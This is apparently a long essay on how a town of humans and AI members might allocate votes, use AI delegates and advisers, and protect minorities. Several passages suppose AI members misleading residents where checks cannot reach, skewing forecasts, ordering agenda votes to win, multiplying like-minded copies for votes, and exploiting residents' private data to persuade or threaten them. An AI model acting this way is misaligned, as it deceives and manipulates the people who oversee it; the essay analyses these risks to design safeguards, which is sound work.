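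A society could decide how many votes to give a group of copies by measuring how differently they vote. By the formula used earlier for independent forecasters, 11 copies whose votes had a correlation of 0.5 would count as 11 / 6, or about 1.8 voters. The copies could cheat by disagreeing on trivial motions and voting together on important ones, such as the budget. The test would also be unfair, since married couples often vote alike and each spouse still gets a full vote.

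A better test would be whether a copy has a life of its own. Suppose a copy of the archivist left the archive ten years ago to run the school library. It has its own memories, friends and bank account, takes no instructions from the original, and wants the town to spend less on the archive. Counting the two as one voter would be hard to defend. The town could also require a copy to permanently give up merging before it gets its own vote, so that no one could gain votes by making temporary copies.

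But an AI could raise a hundred copies that were separate in all these ways and still train them to share its views. So even if a copy is a different person, the town doesn't have to accept unlimited numbers of new voters like it. If AI members vote, the most workable rule is probably to give each lineage one vote, plus another for each copy that has become independent and has a place within a yearly limit on new voters. Independent copies still waiting for a place would have a fair complaint, though human children also have to wait to vote.

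### AI delegates for human voters

AI systems could also take part in elections by casting humans' votes for them, without having votes of their own. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) proposes "voting avatars" as a remedy for low turnout, such as the 8% who took part when Madrid let its citizens vote electronically on plans for one of its main squares. In a short story, Grandi imagines a woman called Sylvia who receives a list of the day's votes each morning and usually ignores it. Her avatar has already looked up opinions and prepared her votes. It learns her views from the votes she casts herself each month, from her emails and social media, and from talking with her after it makes a doubtful choice. Sylvia can read its reasons, and it warns her when a vote clashes with positions she has taken before.

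In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes using such agents to bring back direct democracy. Each citizen's agent would vote on every bill, and the citizen would decide how much freedom to give it and when to step in. This solves the counting problem because the town's 100 residents have 100 votes, and a resident whose delegate runs 110 instances still has only one. Lavi admits that the plan is speculative, mainly because powerful people would have to set it up and then step aside.

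Company shareholders could try the idea first. Fund managers usually vote on behalf of the people whose money they invest. When Vanguard, one of the largest, let some investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible did so. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI that estimates π, the probability that the investor would support a proposal. If v is an investor's share of the votes, total support among n investors is

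v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ

In the town, every resident's v would be 1/100. The designers could also round each probability to a yes or a no before adding, which can change the result. Suppose 60 delegates estimate a 55% chance that their owners support a motion, and the other 40 estimate a 10% chance. The motion passes by 60 votes to 40 with rounding, but gets only 33 + 4 = 37 votes and fails without it. The town would have to choose a method before anyone knew which side it would help.

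### Where delegates go wrong

AI delegates would represent some residents better than others. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce the votes of Americans surveyed about the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The models received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. They picked the candidate the person had voted for about 85% of the time, but their estimates of how some groups voted were wrong by ten percentage points or more.

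The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Asking a model the same question several times did not help, because it kept making the same mistakes, and telling it to be fair could double the error for a group. Removing gender from the profiles reduced the largest error for gender groups by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, but removing race raised the average group error by more than 40%. A delegate with years of information about its owner would probably do better than one given six facts, but residents with little time to train their delegates would then have less accurate ones.

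Mistakes do more damage when they all favour the same side. Suppose 54 residents support a motion, 46 oppose it, and the delegates get 15 votes wrong. If the mistakes are random, the count will average about 53 to 47. If all 15 are in supporters' votes, the motion loses by 61 to 39. Delegates that run on the same model may well share such a bias. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found that a language model giving voting advice in Germany recommended the far-right AfD much more often than an expert model did. The language model hardly ever recommended the left-wing Die Linke or the BSW, a party that split from Die Linke.

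A delegate can also try to vote for what is best for its owner instead of what the owner would choose. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two approaches using 100 invented American voters. In the first, a model predicted each person's vote. In the second, it scored the short-term and long-term effects of each option on that person. In one version, it then chose the option with the higher value of

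U = αu(short) + (1 − α)u(long)

where α is the weight on the short term. When the long term had most of the weight, votes on disputed issues moved towards the model's default, which is the answer it gave without any voter profile. The share of votes matching the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The changes were largest for Republican and low-income profiles.

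On issues where experts largely agree, the second approach moved votes towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' default views already matched the experts' on all of these issues, so the experiment can't show whether the models were judging people's interests well or just returning to those defaults.

Residents might also lose the habit of judging for themselves. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns of "political deskilling", in which people who trust their delegates stop trying to understand what they are voting on. Grandi's Sylvia, by contrast, forms a clearer view by correcting her avatar. Fulay, Demir and colleagues think that explanations from an AI could also draw in investors who now ignore company votes. Both effects are plausible, but deskilling is a greater risk for a resident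 who already studies the budget every year than for an investor who has never read a proposal.

People may not be honest with their delegates either. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models how members strategically reveal their preferences to their AI delegates. A resident who expects the delegates to compromise on power allowances might tell her delegate that she needs 5 kilowatts when 3 would be enough.

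Delegates also have to store their owners' political views, which could leak. Lavi replies that armies and banks manage to protect their digital secrets, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. This reply is weak for a town with very capable AI members, because one that got hold of the delegates' files would know how to persuade or threaten each resident.

The counting problem can also arise through delegates. If the archivist ran all 100, it could control every vote in the town without having one itself. The town could require residents to confirm important votes themselves and limit how many delegates use the same model. But even with a limit of 20, a fault in one model could reverse any result closer than 70 to 30.

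### Whether AI persons are owed a vote

Delegates represent humans, so they don't represent an AI with interests of its own. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an AI whose mind is much like an ordinary adult's. She is subject to laws and economic rules but can't vote, own property or enter binding contracts. Her maker doesn't let her develop or express political views, because these might anger customers. She would seem to have much the same interest in taking part in politics as a human. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also hold that an AI with Rawls's two capacities would be entitled to full political rights, and that the complications this would cause are no reason to deny that it is a person.

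Schwitzgebel considers giving each AI 15% of a vote when there is a 15% chance that it is a person, and finds this unsatisfactory. The AIs would be second-class citizens if they are persons, and if they aren't, large numbers of them could still do great harm with their partial votes. For example, 667 instances could outvote a town of 100 residents.

Some arguments for withholding the vote have weaknesses. One is that resident non-citizens often live under laws they can't vote on, but most of them are citizens somewhere, and Emma is not. Another is that people may feel entitled to favour their own community. Shulman and Bostrom answer that an AI working as an administrator or assistant may belong to that community more than a human stranger on the other side of the world does. They also warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans. A developer could train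 Emma not to want a vote, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that engineered consent protects an AI.

Their better argument is that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. An AI's ability to copy itself can justify special rules about copies. This argument supports a shared vote or a yearly limit, but not complete exclusion. Humans who could duplicate themselves might agree to share a vote with their duplicates, but would be unlikely to agree to lose it.

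Caution is a stronger reason to delay giving AIs the vote, because an AI majority could defeat any attempt to take it back. But the danger comes mostly from having many AI voters. Ten AI members with one vote each could not outvote a united human population. Excluding AIs from voting is therefore easiest to defend while the town cannot reliably trace copies or tell whether an AI is a person. Schwitzgebel would avoid the problem by not creating AIs whose personhood is unclear, but accepts that this could prevent valuable advances.

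In the meantime, the town could let Emma hold and express political views, and give her an advocate who can put a limited number of motions to the council on behalf of her and her copies.

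## How much say more capable members should have

One vote per lineage stops an AI member from multiplying its votes, but it also gives a member that has studied the power station for thirty years the same say as one that has never read a budget. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill objected to this kind of equality among humans and proposed extra votes for educated people because he thought their judgement was worth more. His argument will apply more strongly to AI members than it did to university graduates if AI members become far better than residents at predicting the effects of decisions.

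### The mathematical case for unequal votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed how voting can help a group find the truth, a result now known as Condorcet's jury theorem. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right, such as whether the power station's old turbine will last the winter. The theorem assumes that each voter is right with probability p and that voters' mistakes are independent. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. At p = 0.6, three voters get the answer right 64.8% of the time, and 100 voters about 98% of the time if a coin toss settles ties. If p is below one half, a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

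Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out in 1982 what to do when some voters are better than others. A voter who is right with probability p is p / (1 − p) times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no. For independent voters these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. If both answers are equally likely at the start and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the most accurate rule gives each voter the weight

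w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and picks the answer with the greater total. Someone who only guesses has p = 0.5 and a weight of zero.

Suppose each of the town's 100 residents is right 60% of the time and each of its ten AI members 99% of the time. Each resident has a weight of 0.405, and all the residents together have 40.5. Each AI member has a weight of 4.6, and the ten together have 46. If the AI members agree, they outvote all the residents combined. The same is true whenever each AI member's accuracy is above about 98.3%.

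Mill would have rejected this result, because he insisted that the extra votes must never let the educated outweigh everyone else combined. If all ten AI members did face all 100 residents, the formula would give odds of about 220 to 1 that the AI members were right. But a hundred independent people who are each right 60% of the time would almost never all agree, so a town that saw such a split should suspect that one of the assumptions was wrong, perhaps because the residents all had something at stake that the AI members didn't.

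### What the calculation assumes

The assumption that members make mistakes independently is badly wrong for copies of one model. If the ten AI members share a model and always err together, they should count as one voter with the combined weight of about 11 humans. They would still decide close votes. If the residents split 55 to 45, the majority's margin of ten has a weight of 4.05, and the AI members can reverse the result. At 56 to 44, the margin of twelve has a weight of 4.9, and the resident majority wins.

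Correcting for correlation doesn't always help the humans, because residents make shared mistakes too. If they all read the same newspaper and their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, then by the earlier formula 100 of them are worth about nine independent forecasters. Their total weight would then be roughly 3.7, less than that of a single AI member.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer. Whether the turbine will last is such a question, but whether the town should spend its money on the school or the archive may not be. Most motions involve both kinds. Whether to buy a second turbine depends on how likely the first is to fail and on how much a cold night matters compared with a new classroom. An AI member could estimate the risk of failure better than anyone and still have no special claim to decide which matters more. Some philosophers think moral questions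 have right answers too, but the town would have no way to check which members get them right.

Even for factual questions, the less capable members have to measure the competence of the more capable ones. Suppose the town gives an AI member 100 questions with known answers and it gets one wrong. Its measured accuracy is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.5% to 99.97%. Its weight could therefore be anywhere between 2.9 and 8.3, so ten such members together might have well under the residents' total weight or twice as much. A perfect score would be even less useful, because the formula would give that member infinite weight. To narrow this range, the town would need thousands of test questions whose answers residents could find out. Even then, an AI could do well at predicting tomorrow's demand for power and badly at predicting the effects of a tax over twenty years. It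 could also answer honestly whenever the town could check and mislead it on everything else.

Finally, the calculation assumes that members want the same thing and vote for what they believe is right. Suppose the AI members' interests conflict with the residents' on one question in ten, and they vote for whatever suits them. From the residents' point of view, each AI member is right only 89% of the time, and its weight falls from 4.6 to 2.1. The real loss is larger, because all ten AI members would vote against the residents on the same questions.

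### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund thinks the case for epistocracy, his term for rule by the knowledgeable, would fail even if someone did know best. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to decide his meals. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

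He holds that people who must obey a decision are owed a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people will disagree about who is wise enough to rule, so no group can claim power on the grounds that it is wiser. He adds, against Mill, that educated people might share biases that cancel out the benefits of their education, and that nobody may be able to identify these biases in advance. The same worry applies to AI members from a handful of developers, since they might also share biases.

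Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, replies that ignorant voters also exercise power over other people and need to justify it. He has a point. A resident who may freeze if the turbine fails has a strong interest in the town getting the answer right, and Estlund himself thinks that democracy owes some of its authority to making better decisions than chance would. But the town can serve that interest by using the best forecast, which doesn't require giving the forecaster extra votes on the school.

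### Authority that people cannot assess

People already accept binding decisions from bodies that know more than they do, such as central banks and courts. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether their reasons for doing so would extend to a superintelligent AI. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government all tacitly assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds.

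Some familiar arguments against rule by experts depend on this assumption. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of guardians had ever shown the knowledge and virtue needed to rule, but a superintelligence might have the knowledge. Hélène Landemore argues that many people with different ways of thinking can outperform a few experts. Rost points out that nobody has shown that such a group can outperform a quite different kind of mind.

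The usual safeguards also depend on overseers being able to judge performance. Legislators can read a central bank's explanations, question its governor, and replace the governor if inflation stays too high. These checks normally work separately, so a secretive bank may still have to answer questions. But they all fail together if legislators can't judge how well the bank is doing.

Rost thinks the most promising justification for AI authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They need to judge its record but don't have to understand its reasoning. The residents could accept an AI member's heating schedule because their homes had been warmer since it took over. But they would need to know how warm the homes would have been otherwise, and a very capable AI might influence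 the figures they used to judge it.

Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited mandate, regular renewal and a human override, and tests it against six requirements. Even if it sincerely tries to do its job, it fails four of them for reasons that better engineering alone would not remove. Better institutions might keep the AI within its mandate and avoid dependence on a single system. Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet for the other two requirements, which are giving citizens reasons they can assess and leaving them able to contest the AI's power.

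This conclusion is probably too pessimistic for decisions whose results are easier to check than to find. An AI might need a difficult search to divide 330 kilowatts among 110 members with very different needs, but a resident could check with a calculator that the shares total no more than 330 kilowatts and that every home gets at least 2. Rost does suggest restricting an AI's authority to areas where people can judge the outcomes. The limits of an AI member's authority in the town should therefore depend on what residents can verify rather than on what the AI does best.

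### Using AI judgement without giving up the decision

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, but did not let its score determine a sentence. Rost doubts that this distinction between advice and authority would hold if the adviser were far more capable than the judge, because it relies on judges being able to reach their own view.

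Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decisions altogether, because taking part has value beyond the result and because people who disagree deeply need fair and open procedures. They would instead use the models in public debate, to help citizens find information and hold leaders to account. Their argument concerns AI as a tool for human voters, so it doesn't settle what the town owes an AI member that is a person. But it does suggest several ways to use AI members' knowledge without giving them extra votes.

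| Arrangement | What the AI does | What residents decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an option | Everything | It may persuade people of something false |
| Drafting | Writes the motions | Which motions pass | It can choose the options and their order |
| Forecasting | Predicts what each option would do | The goals and the option | Nobody tests forecasts about rejected options |
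| Ratification | Makes a provisional decision | Whether to approve it | Rejecting it may leave residents worse off |

**Advice** works best if residents form their own views first. A resident who is right 60% of the time should normally defer to an AI adviser who is right 99% of the time. But if everyone defers, the vote repeats the adviser's opinion and is wrong 1% of the time. If the residents vote before hearing the advice, and the town then counts the AI's opinion as one vote with weight 4.6, the combined answer is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. The residents' independent judgements are individually weak, but together they correct some of the AI's mistakes.

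**Drafting** can give an AI a great deal of power without any vote. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that AI agents can already write legislation and even constitutions, interpret contracts and produce opinions like those of a judge. Suppose the town can afford only one of three projects, and the residents rank them as follows:

- 34 residents prefer heating, then the school, then the archive.
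- 33 prefer the school, then the archive, then heating.
- 33 prefer the archive, then heating, then the school.

In votes between pairs, heating beats the school, the school beats the archive, and the archive beats heating. An AI that wants the archive to win can propose voting first between heating and the school, then between the winner and the archive. Other orders would let heating or the school win. The town should therefore let someone other than the AI set the order of votes, and an AI that drafts a rule should not also interpret it in disputes. An AI could still help draft compromises between groups that disagree.

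**Forecasting** separates facts from goals most clearly. Residents might decide that no home should fall below 18 degrees, then ask the AI members how likely each of two plans is to achieve this. The town can encourage honest forecasts by scoring them with a penalty of (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An AI that believes the chance is 90% expects a penalty of 0.09 if it reports 90%, and 0.18 if it reports 60%.

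However, the town can score only forecasts about the plan it adopts. An AI that dislikes the second plan could predict that it will fail, and if the residents believe this and reject the plan, they will never find out whether the prediction was true. For low-stakes decisions, such as a week's heating schedule, the town could sometimes choose a plan at random to discourage dishonest forecasts. For a new power station, it would have to compare forecasts from AI members that have different developers and interests.

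**Ratification** suits decisions that residents can check but don't have time to make. However, they can only choose between the AI's proposal and whatever happens if they reject it. If rejection would leave homes with the 150 kilowatts in last year's budget, residents who want 250 would probably accept 160. Letting them amend the proposal or consider a rival draft would help. Reading 500 decisions a day for five minutes each would take about 42 hours, so residents would have to check a random sample and the most important cases. If they got into the habit of approving proposals, their own judgement might decline.

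The best default for the town is probably to have the AI members make forecasts and the human residents choose the goals. Forecasting is the AI members' main advantage, and that advantage matters least in choosing goals.

### How AI advice changes group decisions

Of these arrangements, advice gives the more capable member the least formal power, but an adviser can still change what a group does. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,283 people in 307 games. Groups of about five played five rounds, and in each round every player received ten tokens and chose how many to contribute towards preventing an imaginary flood. If the group gave an average of at least six tokens each, everyone kept the rest. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose their remaining tokens.

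Players in the control group made a single choice. Others made a provisional choice, either read a fixed message or talked to an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. The assistant encouraged either generous or selfish behaviour. In some games it also tailored its arguments to the player's answers to a test of how they share money with others.

| Condition | Successful rounds (of 5) | Average contribution (of 10) | Average bonus |
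|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed cooperative message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistant had a clear effect in the first round, but this effect then faded. The selfish assistant's effect was larger and lasted throughout the game. Tailored selfish advice reduced contributions by only 14% compared with the control group, but it reduced the number of successful rounds by 46%, because a small shortfall was enough to miss the target. Players who received selfish advice also ended up with less money.

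The experiment doesn't show that selfishness is inherently easier to promote. The selfish assistant usually suggested giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative one usually suggested giving one more. The control group also succeeded in three quarters of its rounds, so there was more room for decline than improvement. But the size of the effect still matters to the town. If an AI member persuades six residents to switch from yes to no, the margin changes by 12 votes, more than the ten AI members could change it by casting one vote each.

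Limiting AI members' votes therefore does little to limit their influence if they can talk to every resident in private. The town could require them to publish any advice they give on a motion, so that others can answer it. It could also record residents' provisional votes before the advice and their final votes afterwards, as in the experiment. A large shift in favour of the adviser's own interests would be a reason to delay the decision.

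### AI systems on company boards

At least one large organisation says it has given an AI a vote. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that a system called SKAI had become a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report, dates SKAI's election to 26 September 2025 and records that it took part in six of the seven board meetings in the rest of the year.

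The appointment was real, but its legal basis is doubtful. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, notes that under Kazakhstan's company law a director "may only be a natural person". The fund relies on a separate law that lets the government, its only shareholder, elect the board. Ospanov replies that this law covers who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. Directors also may not delegate their work, yet people have to upload SKAI's documents, set up its participation and perhaps sign its ballots. This is a practical problem because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting. Ospanov advises investors to seek compensation guarantees in case a court overturns a decision that SKAI took part in.

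The fund's own documents describe SKAI's position in different ways. The fund told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but *Board of Directors*, a page of Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 sustainability report, lists SKAI as an ordinary member and four humans as the only independent directors. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, from a draft Hong Kong listing document for the national railway company, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". In September 2026, Dominican Republic Post's *Inside Kazakhstan’s push to become a regional AI centre*, a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, still described SKAI as having voting rights.

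SKAI has little formal power. The board decides by simple majority and had eight members at the end of 2025. If all eight vote and the chair has no casting vote, SKAI can change the result only when the other seven split four to three in favor of a motion. Its attendance record doesn't show whether this has ever happened. Whoever chooses SKAI's documents and settings may have more influence over its vote than SKAI does.

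The fund said it introduced SKAI partly to improve oversight. In November 2026, investigators detained the fund's chief executive on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and the president then ordered an overhaul (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). This is not evidence that SKAI voted badly, but an AI director that relies on others for its information can easily miss what they want to hide.

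International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi gave its AI system, Aiden Insight, a more modest role. According to Ospanov, it is a board observer that follows discussions and offers analysis as they happen. Directors can therefore use its analysis without having to decide whose vote the AI is casting.

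## Protecting minorities and dissenters

Any way of allocating votes leaves some members outvoted. How much protection they need depends on who they are, and there are three cases to distinguish.

In the first case, the town has admitted more AI members and now has 1,000, each with its own vote, alongside 100 humans. In the second, the original town, there are ten AI members and 100 humans. In the third, 40 humans and five AI members want to abolish the night cap, and the other 65 members want to keep it. The humans in the first case and the AI members in the second are outnumbered by the same proportion, since the majority holds 90.9% of the votes in both (1,000 of 1,100 and 100 of 110).

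### Losing sometimes and losing always

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* says democracy's merit is that it "institutionalizes losing". Losers keep their political standing and can reopen the decision later. This is fair to the 45 opponents of the night cap, because they will probably split up when the town votes on the school, and many of them will be on the winning side. The members who outvoted them also have a reason to be moderate, since they may lose next time.

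A permanent minority benefits much less from majority rule. If every vote were a coin toss, a member would lose ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. But a hundred humans facing 1,000 AI members that always vote together would lose every time the two groups disagreed. The majority would not have to persuade them or offer concessions for their support. Even if each decision were defensible by itself, the humans would complain that their votes never change anything.

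An outnumbered group can still win votes when the majority is divided. Suppose the 1,000 AI members belong to four blocs of 250. A motion needs 551 votes, so when the blocs split two against two, the humans decide the result. This is a reason for the town to admit AI members from several developers. But the blocs might still unite whenever AI interests clashed with human ones, which is when the humans would most need protection.

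### Why a 90% threshold protects nobody

The usual remedy is to require more than a bare majority. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained how a self-interested person would choose the threshold. A higher threshold reduces the harm that others can do to her by outvoting her, but decisions take more time and effort. She should choose the threshold that minimizes her combined loss from both. Suppose a resident expects to lose 10 units a year to hostile decisions under majority rule, 4 under a two-thirds rule and none under unanimity, and to lose another 1, 3 and 40 units, respectively, to bargaining. Her total loss is smallest under the two-thirds rule, at 7 units.

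This calculation assumes that coalitions shift, so that each rise in the threshold makes it a little harder to assemble one against her. Against a united bloc, her expected loss stays the same until the threshold exceeds the bloc's share of the votes. In the town of 1,100, the AI members have 1,000 votes, which is enough to meet even a 90% rule, since that requires 990. Repealing the winter heating rule takes only three quarters of the votes, so they could do it without any human votes.

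A higher threshold helps only slightly. At 91%, the AI members need 1,001 votes, so they have to win over one resident. At 95%, they need 45 residents, but then any 56 members can block a motion, even if all 56 are AI. If the AI population grows to 10,000, its share rises to 99%, enough to meet either threshold without any residents.

A group veto works regardless of the total number of members. The charter could let any 51 of the 100 humans block a change to heating, voting rights or the terms of membership, and they could still do so if there were 10,000 AI members. Giving the AI members their own veto would protect them in the original town.

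| Protection | 100 humans, 1,000 AI members | 10 AI members, 100 humans | 45 mixed opponents of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% threshold | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Vetoes for humans and for AI members | Works | Works | Fails, as most of each group may disagree with them |
| Proportional share of the budget | 9.1% | 9.1% | None, unless they organise as a group |
| Self-rule | Homes and schools | The AI members' own archives and projects | Rarely possible |

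Entrenched rights can protect all three minorities, but only if the rule for changing those rights also protects them. A right that 90% of members can repeal does not protect the outnumbered humans. The town could require the consent of a majority in each group, or forbid repeal altogether, as Germany's constitution does for its guarantee of human dignity. But forbidding repeal also preserves mistakes. A guarantee of 2 kilowatts per home might be too little in a colder decade and wasteful once every house had better insulation. Someone also has to interpret the right, and a court made up of AI members could rule that a home at 9 degrees satisfies a right to heating.

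### Power-sharing and its price

The political scientist Arend Lijphart studied countries such as the Netherlands and Belgium, where democracy had survived deep religious or linguistic divisions. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he attributed this to four arrangements: leaders of all the main groups govern together, each group can veto decisions on its vital interests, groups receive public money and jobs in proportion to their size, and each group runs its own affairs.

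Sharing office with the majority gives a minority information and a chance to argue. On a council of 11, the humans would have one seat and could lose every vote ten to one, but they would at least hear about a plan to cut the heating before it took effect.

Proportional shares let a group that is always outvoted make some of the decisions. In a society of 100 humans and 1,000 AI members, the humans could control 91 units of each thousand in the budget, or choose one of every eleven new projects. Unlike a veto, which can only block projects, a share lets them start one, such as a clinic. But the share shrinks as the AI population grows, and with 10,000 AI members it would be about 1%. People need the same amount of heat however many AI members there are, so for necessities a fixed minimum per person is safer than a proportion.

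Self-rule suits decisions whose effects stay within a group. The Dutch state, for example, funded Catholic, Protestant and secular schools on equal terms and let each community run its own. In a town of humans and AIs, the humans could likewise run their school. The AI members have a weaker claim to sole control over their retraining, because an update that makes one of them careless with the water pumps affects everybody. Self-rule can also leave dissenters inside the group worse off, for instance if most of the humans want a school policy that a few families hate.

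The veto is the strongest of Lijphart's protections and has the largest drawbacks. Suppose a new turbine would give the AI members 1,000 units of benefit and cause the humans 50 units of harm from noise. Without a veto, the AI members build it and the humans lose 50. A veto lets the humans demand compensation, and any payment between 50 and 1,000 would leave both groups better off. But if the humans insist on 900, the AI members offer 100, and each month of delay wastes 80 units, a year of bargaining wastes 960 of the 1,000 units.

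Individual vetoes would be worse, because if each of the 100 residents could block the turbine and demanded 15 units, the total would be 1,500 and nobody would build it. Requiring 51 residents for a veto would avoid this, but the AI members could defeat the veto by paying 50 residents 10 units each and leaving the other 50 with the noise. If 34 residents could trigger the veto, it would be harder to bribe enough of them, but easier for a small group to hold out for more money.

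Cyprus shows how badly deadlock can end. Its 1960 constitution required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot representatives for tax laws. In 1961 the Turkish Cypriot representatives refused to extend the existing taxes because of a dispute with the Greek Cypriots over other promises in the constitution. In 1963 the president proposed abolishing the vetoes, and fighting broke out within weeks.

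Belgium uses a milder procedure. Three quarters of a language group's members of parliament can suspend a bill they consider seriously harmful to relations between the communities. The cabinet, which has equal numbers of French- and Dutch-speaking ministers apart from the prime minister, then has 30 days to propose a solution. The town could use a delay of this kind for most disputes and keep the full veto for a short list, such as heating and the right to vote, because a majority willing to wait could still pass its measure after a delay.

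### Taking in dissent before the vote

Many disputes might never reach a veto if the motion took account of objections earlier. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator for this purpose at Google DeepMind, the Habermas Machine, in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

In small groups, usually of five, each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts and showed the group the winners. The participants ranked these, wrote critiques of the top one, and received revised versions to rank again.

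In one comparison, 439 participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had instructions and a bonus for success but were not professionals. In the main experiments, with 1,692 people, groups moved towards agreement, and the gap between the larger and smaller sides of a question grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, and their groups did not become less divided.

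Tessler and colleagues found mixed effects on minorities. Where groups disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to its share, and 0.36 after the critiques, so the critiques gave dissenters extra influence over the wording. But people's own views moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%. The researchers found no sign that people had shifted merely because they saw more statements leaning towards the majority.

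The experiments used groups of five, where one dissenter is 20% of the group, so they did not test minorities as small as 9.1%. They also had no AI participants. If the archivist drafted the statements in a dispute about the archive's budget, it would be mediating a dispute in which it had an interest, so the town should use a drafter with nothing at stake.

Critics have objected to the machine's aim as well as its methods. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine overvalues agreement and reduces people to supplying and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related objection that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. A statement that everyone can accept may leave out a permanent minority's complaint. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and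 the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the machine describe where people disagree. As a partial remedy, the town could publish that description next to the common statement.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay by the machine's designers, acknowledges that the model predicting people's rankings may misread members of under-represented groups or people who express themselves less clearly. It also warns that statements written for very large groups could become short and bland. Some people may choose not to take part. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a survey of 1,850 Germans found that they were less willing to join deliberation if AI would facilitate it.

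### A veto for any group

The Habermas Machine's simulated election uses a majoritarian rule, so it treats minorities well only on average. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with an example in which a model drafts 100 statements, of which 99 are neutral and interchangeable and one insults a minority. Because the rule ignores duplicates, the insult wins if even a slight majority prefers it.

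They propose a guarantee based on the "proportional veto core", an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Suppose t of the n members form a coalition. They can block a draft if there is a set of other drafts that all of them prefer to it, and that set makes up more than

1 − t/n

of all the drafts. A coalition of 30% can therefore block a draft if its members all prefer the same 70% or more of the alternatives, give or take a rounding rule.

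Suppose a model has written 110 draft budgets for the 100 humans and 1,000 AI members. The humans can block a draft if they all prefer more than 100 of the others to it, so if they rank the drafts alike, they can rule out their nine least favourite. The AI members can likewise rule out their 99 least favourite. If the two groups rank the drafts in opposite orders, two budgets survive, and the humans rank them 100th and 101st. The humans avoid the very worst outcomes, but this protection is much weaker than a group veto.

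It is more useful to the opponents of the night cap. With 45 of 110 members, they could rule out the 44 drafts they liked least, without anyone having named them as a protected group in advance. At least one draft always survives, so there would be no deadlock. However, the protection depends on who writes the drafts. Chooi and colleagues accept that members must find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable. If all 110 draft budgets cut the heating, the humans would have no draft worth keeping.

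### Breaking a rule in protest

Members who lose the vote may break the rule openly to get it changed. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a procedure for telling such protests apart from other deliberate breaches. It first establishes that a member broke a rule, then classifies the breach, and then chooses a response. The archivist could exceed the night cap in any of four ways:

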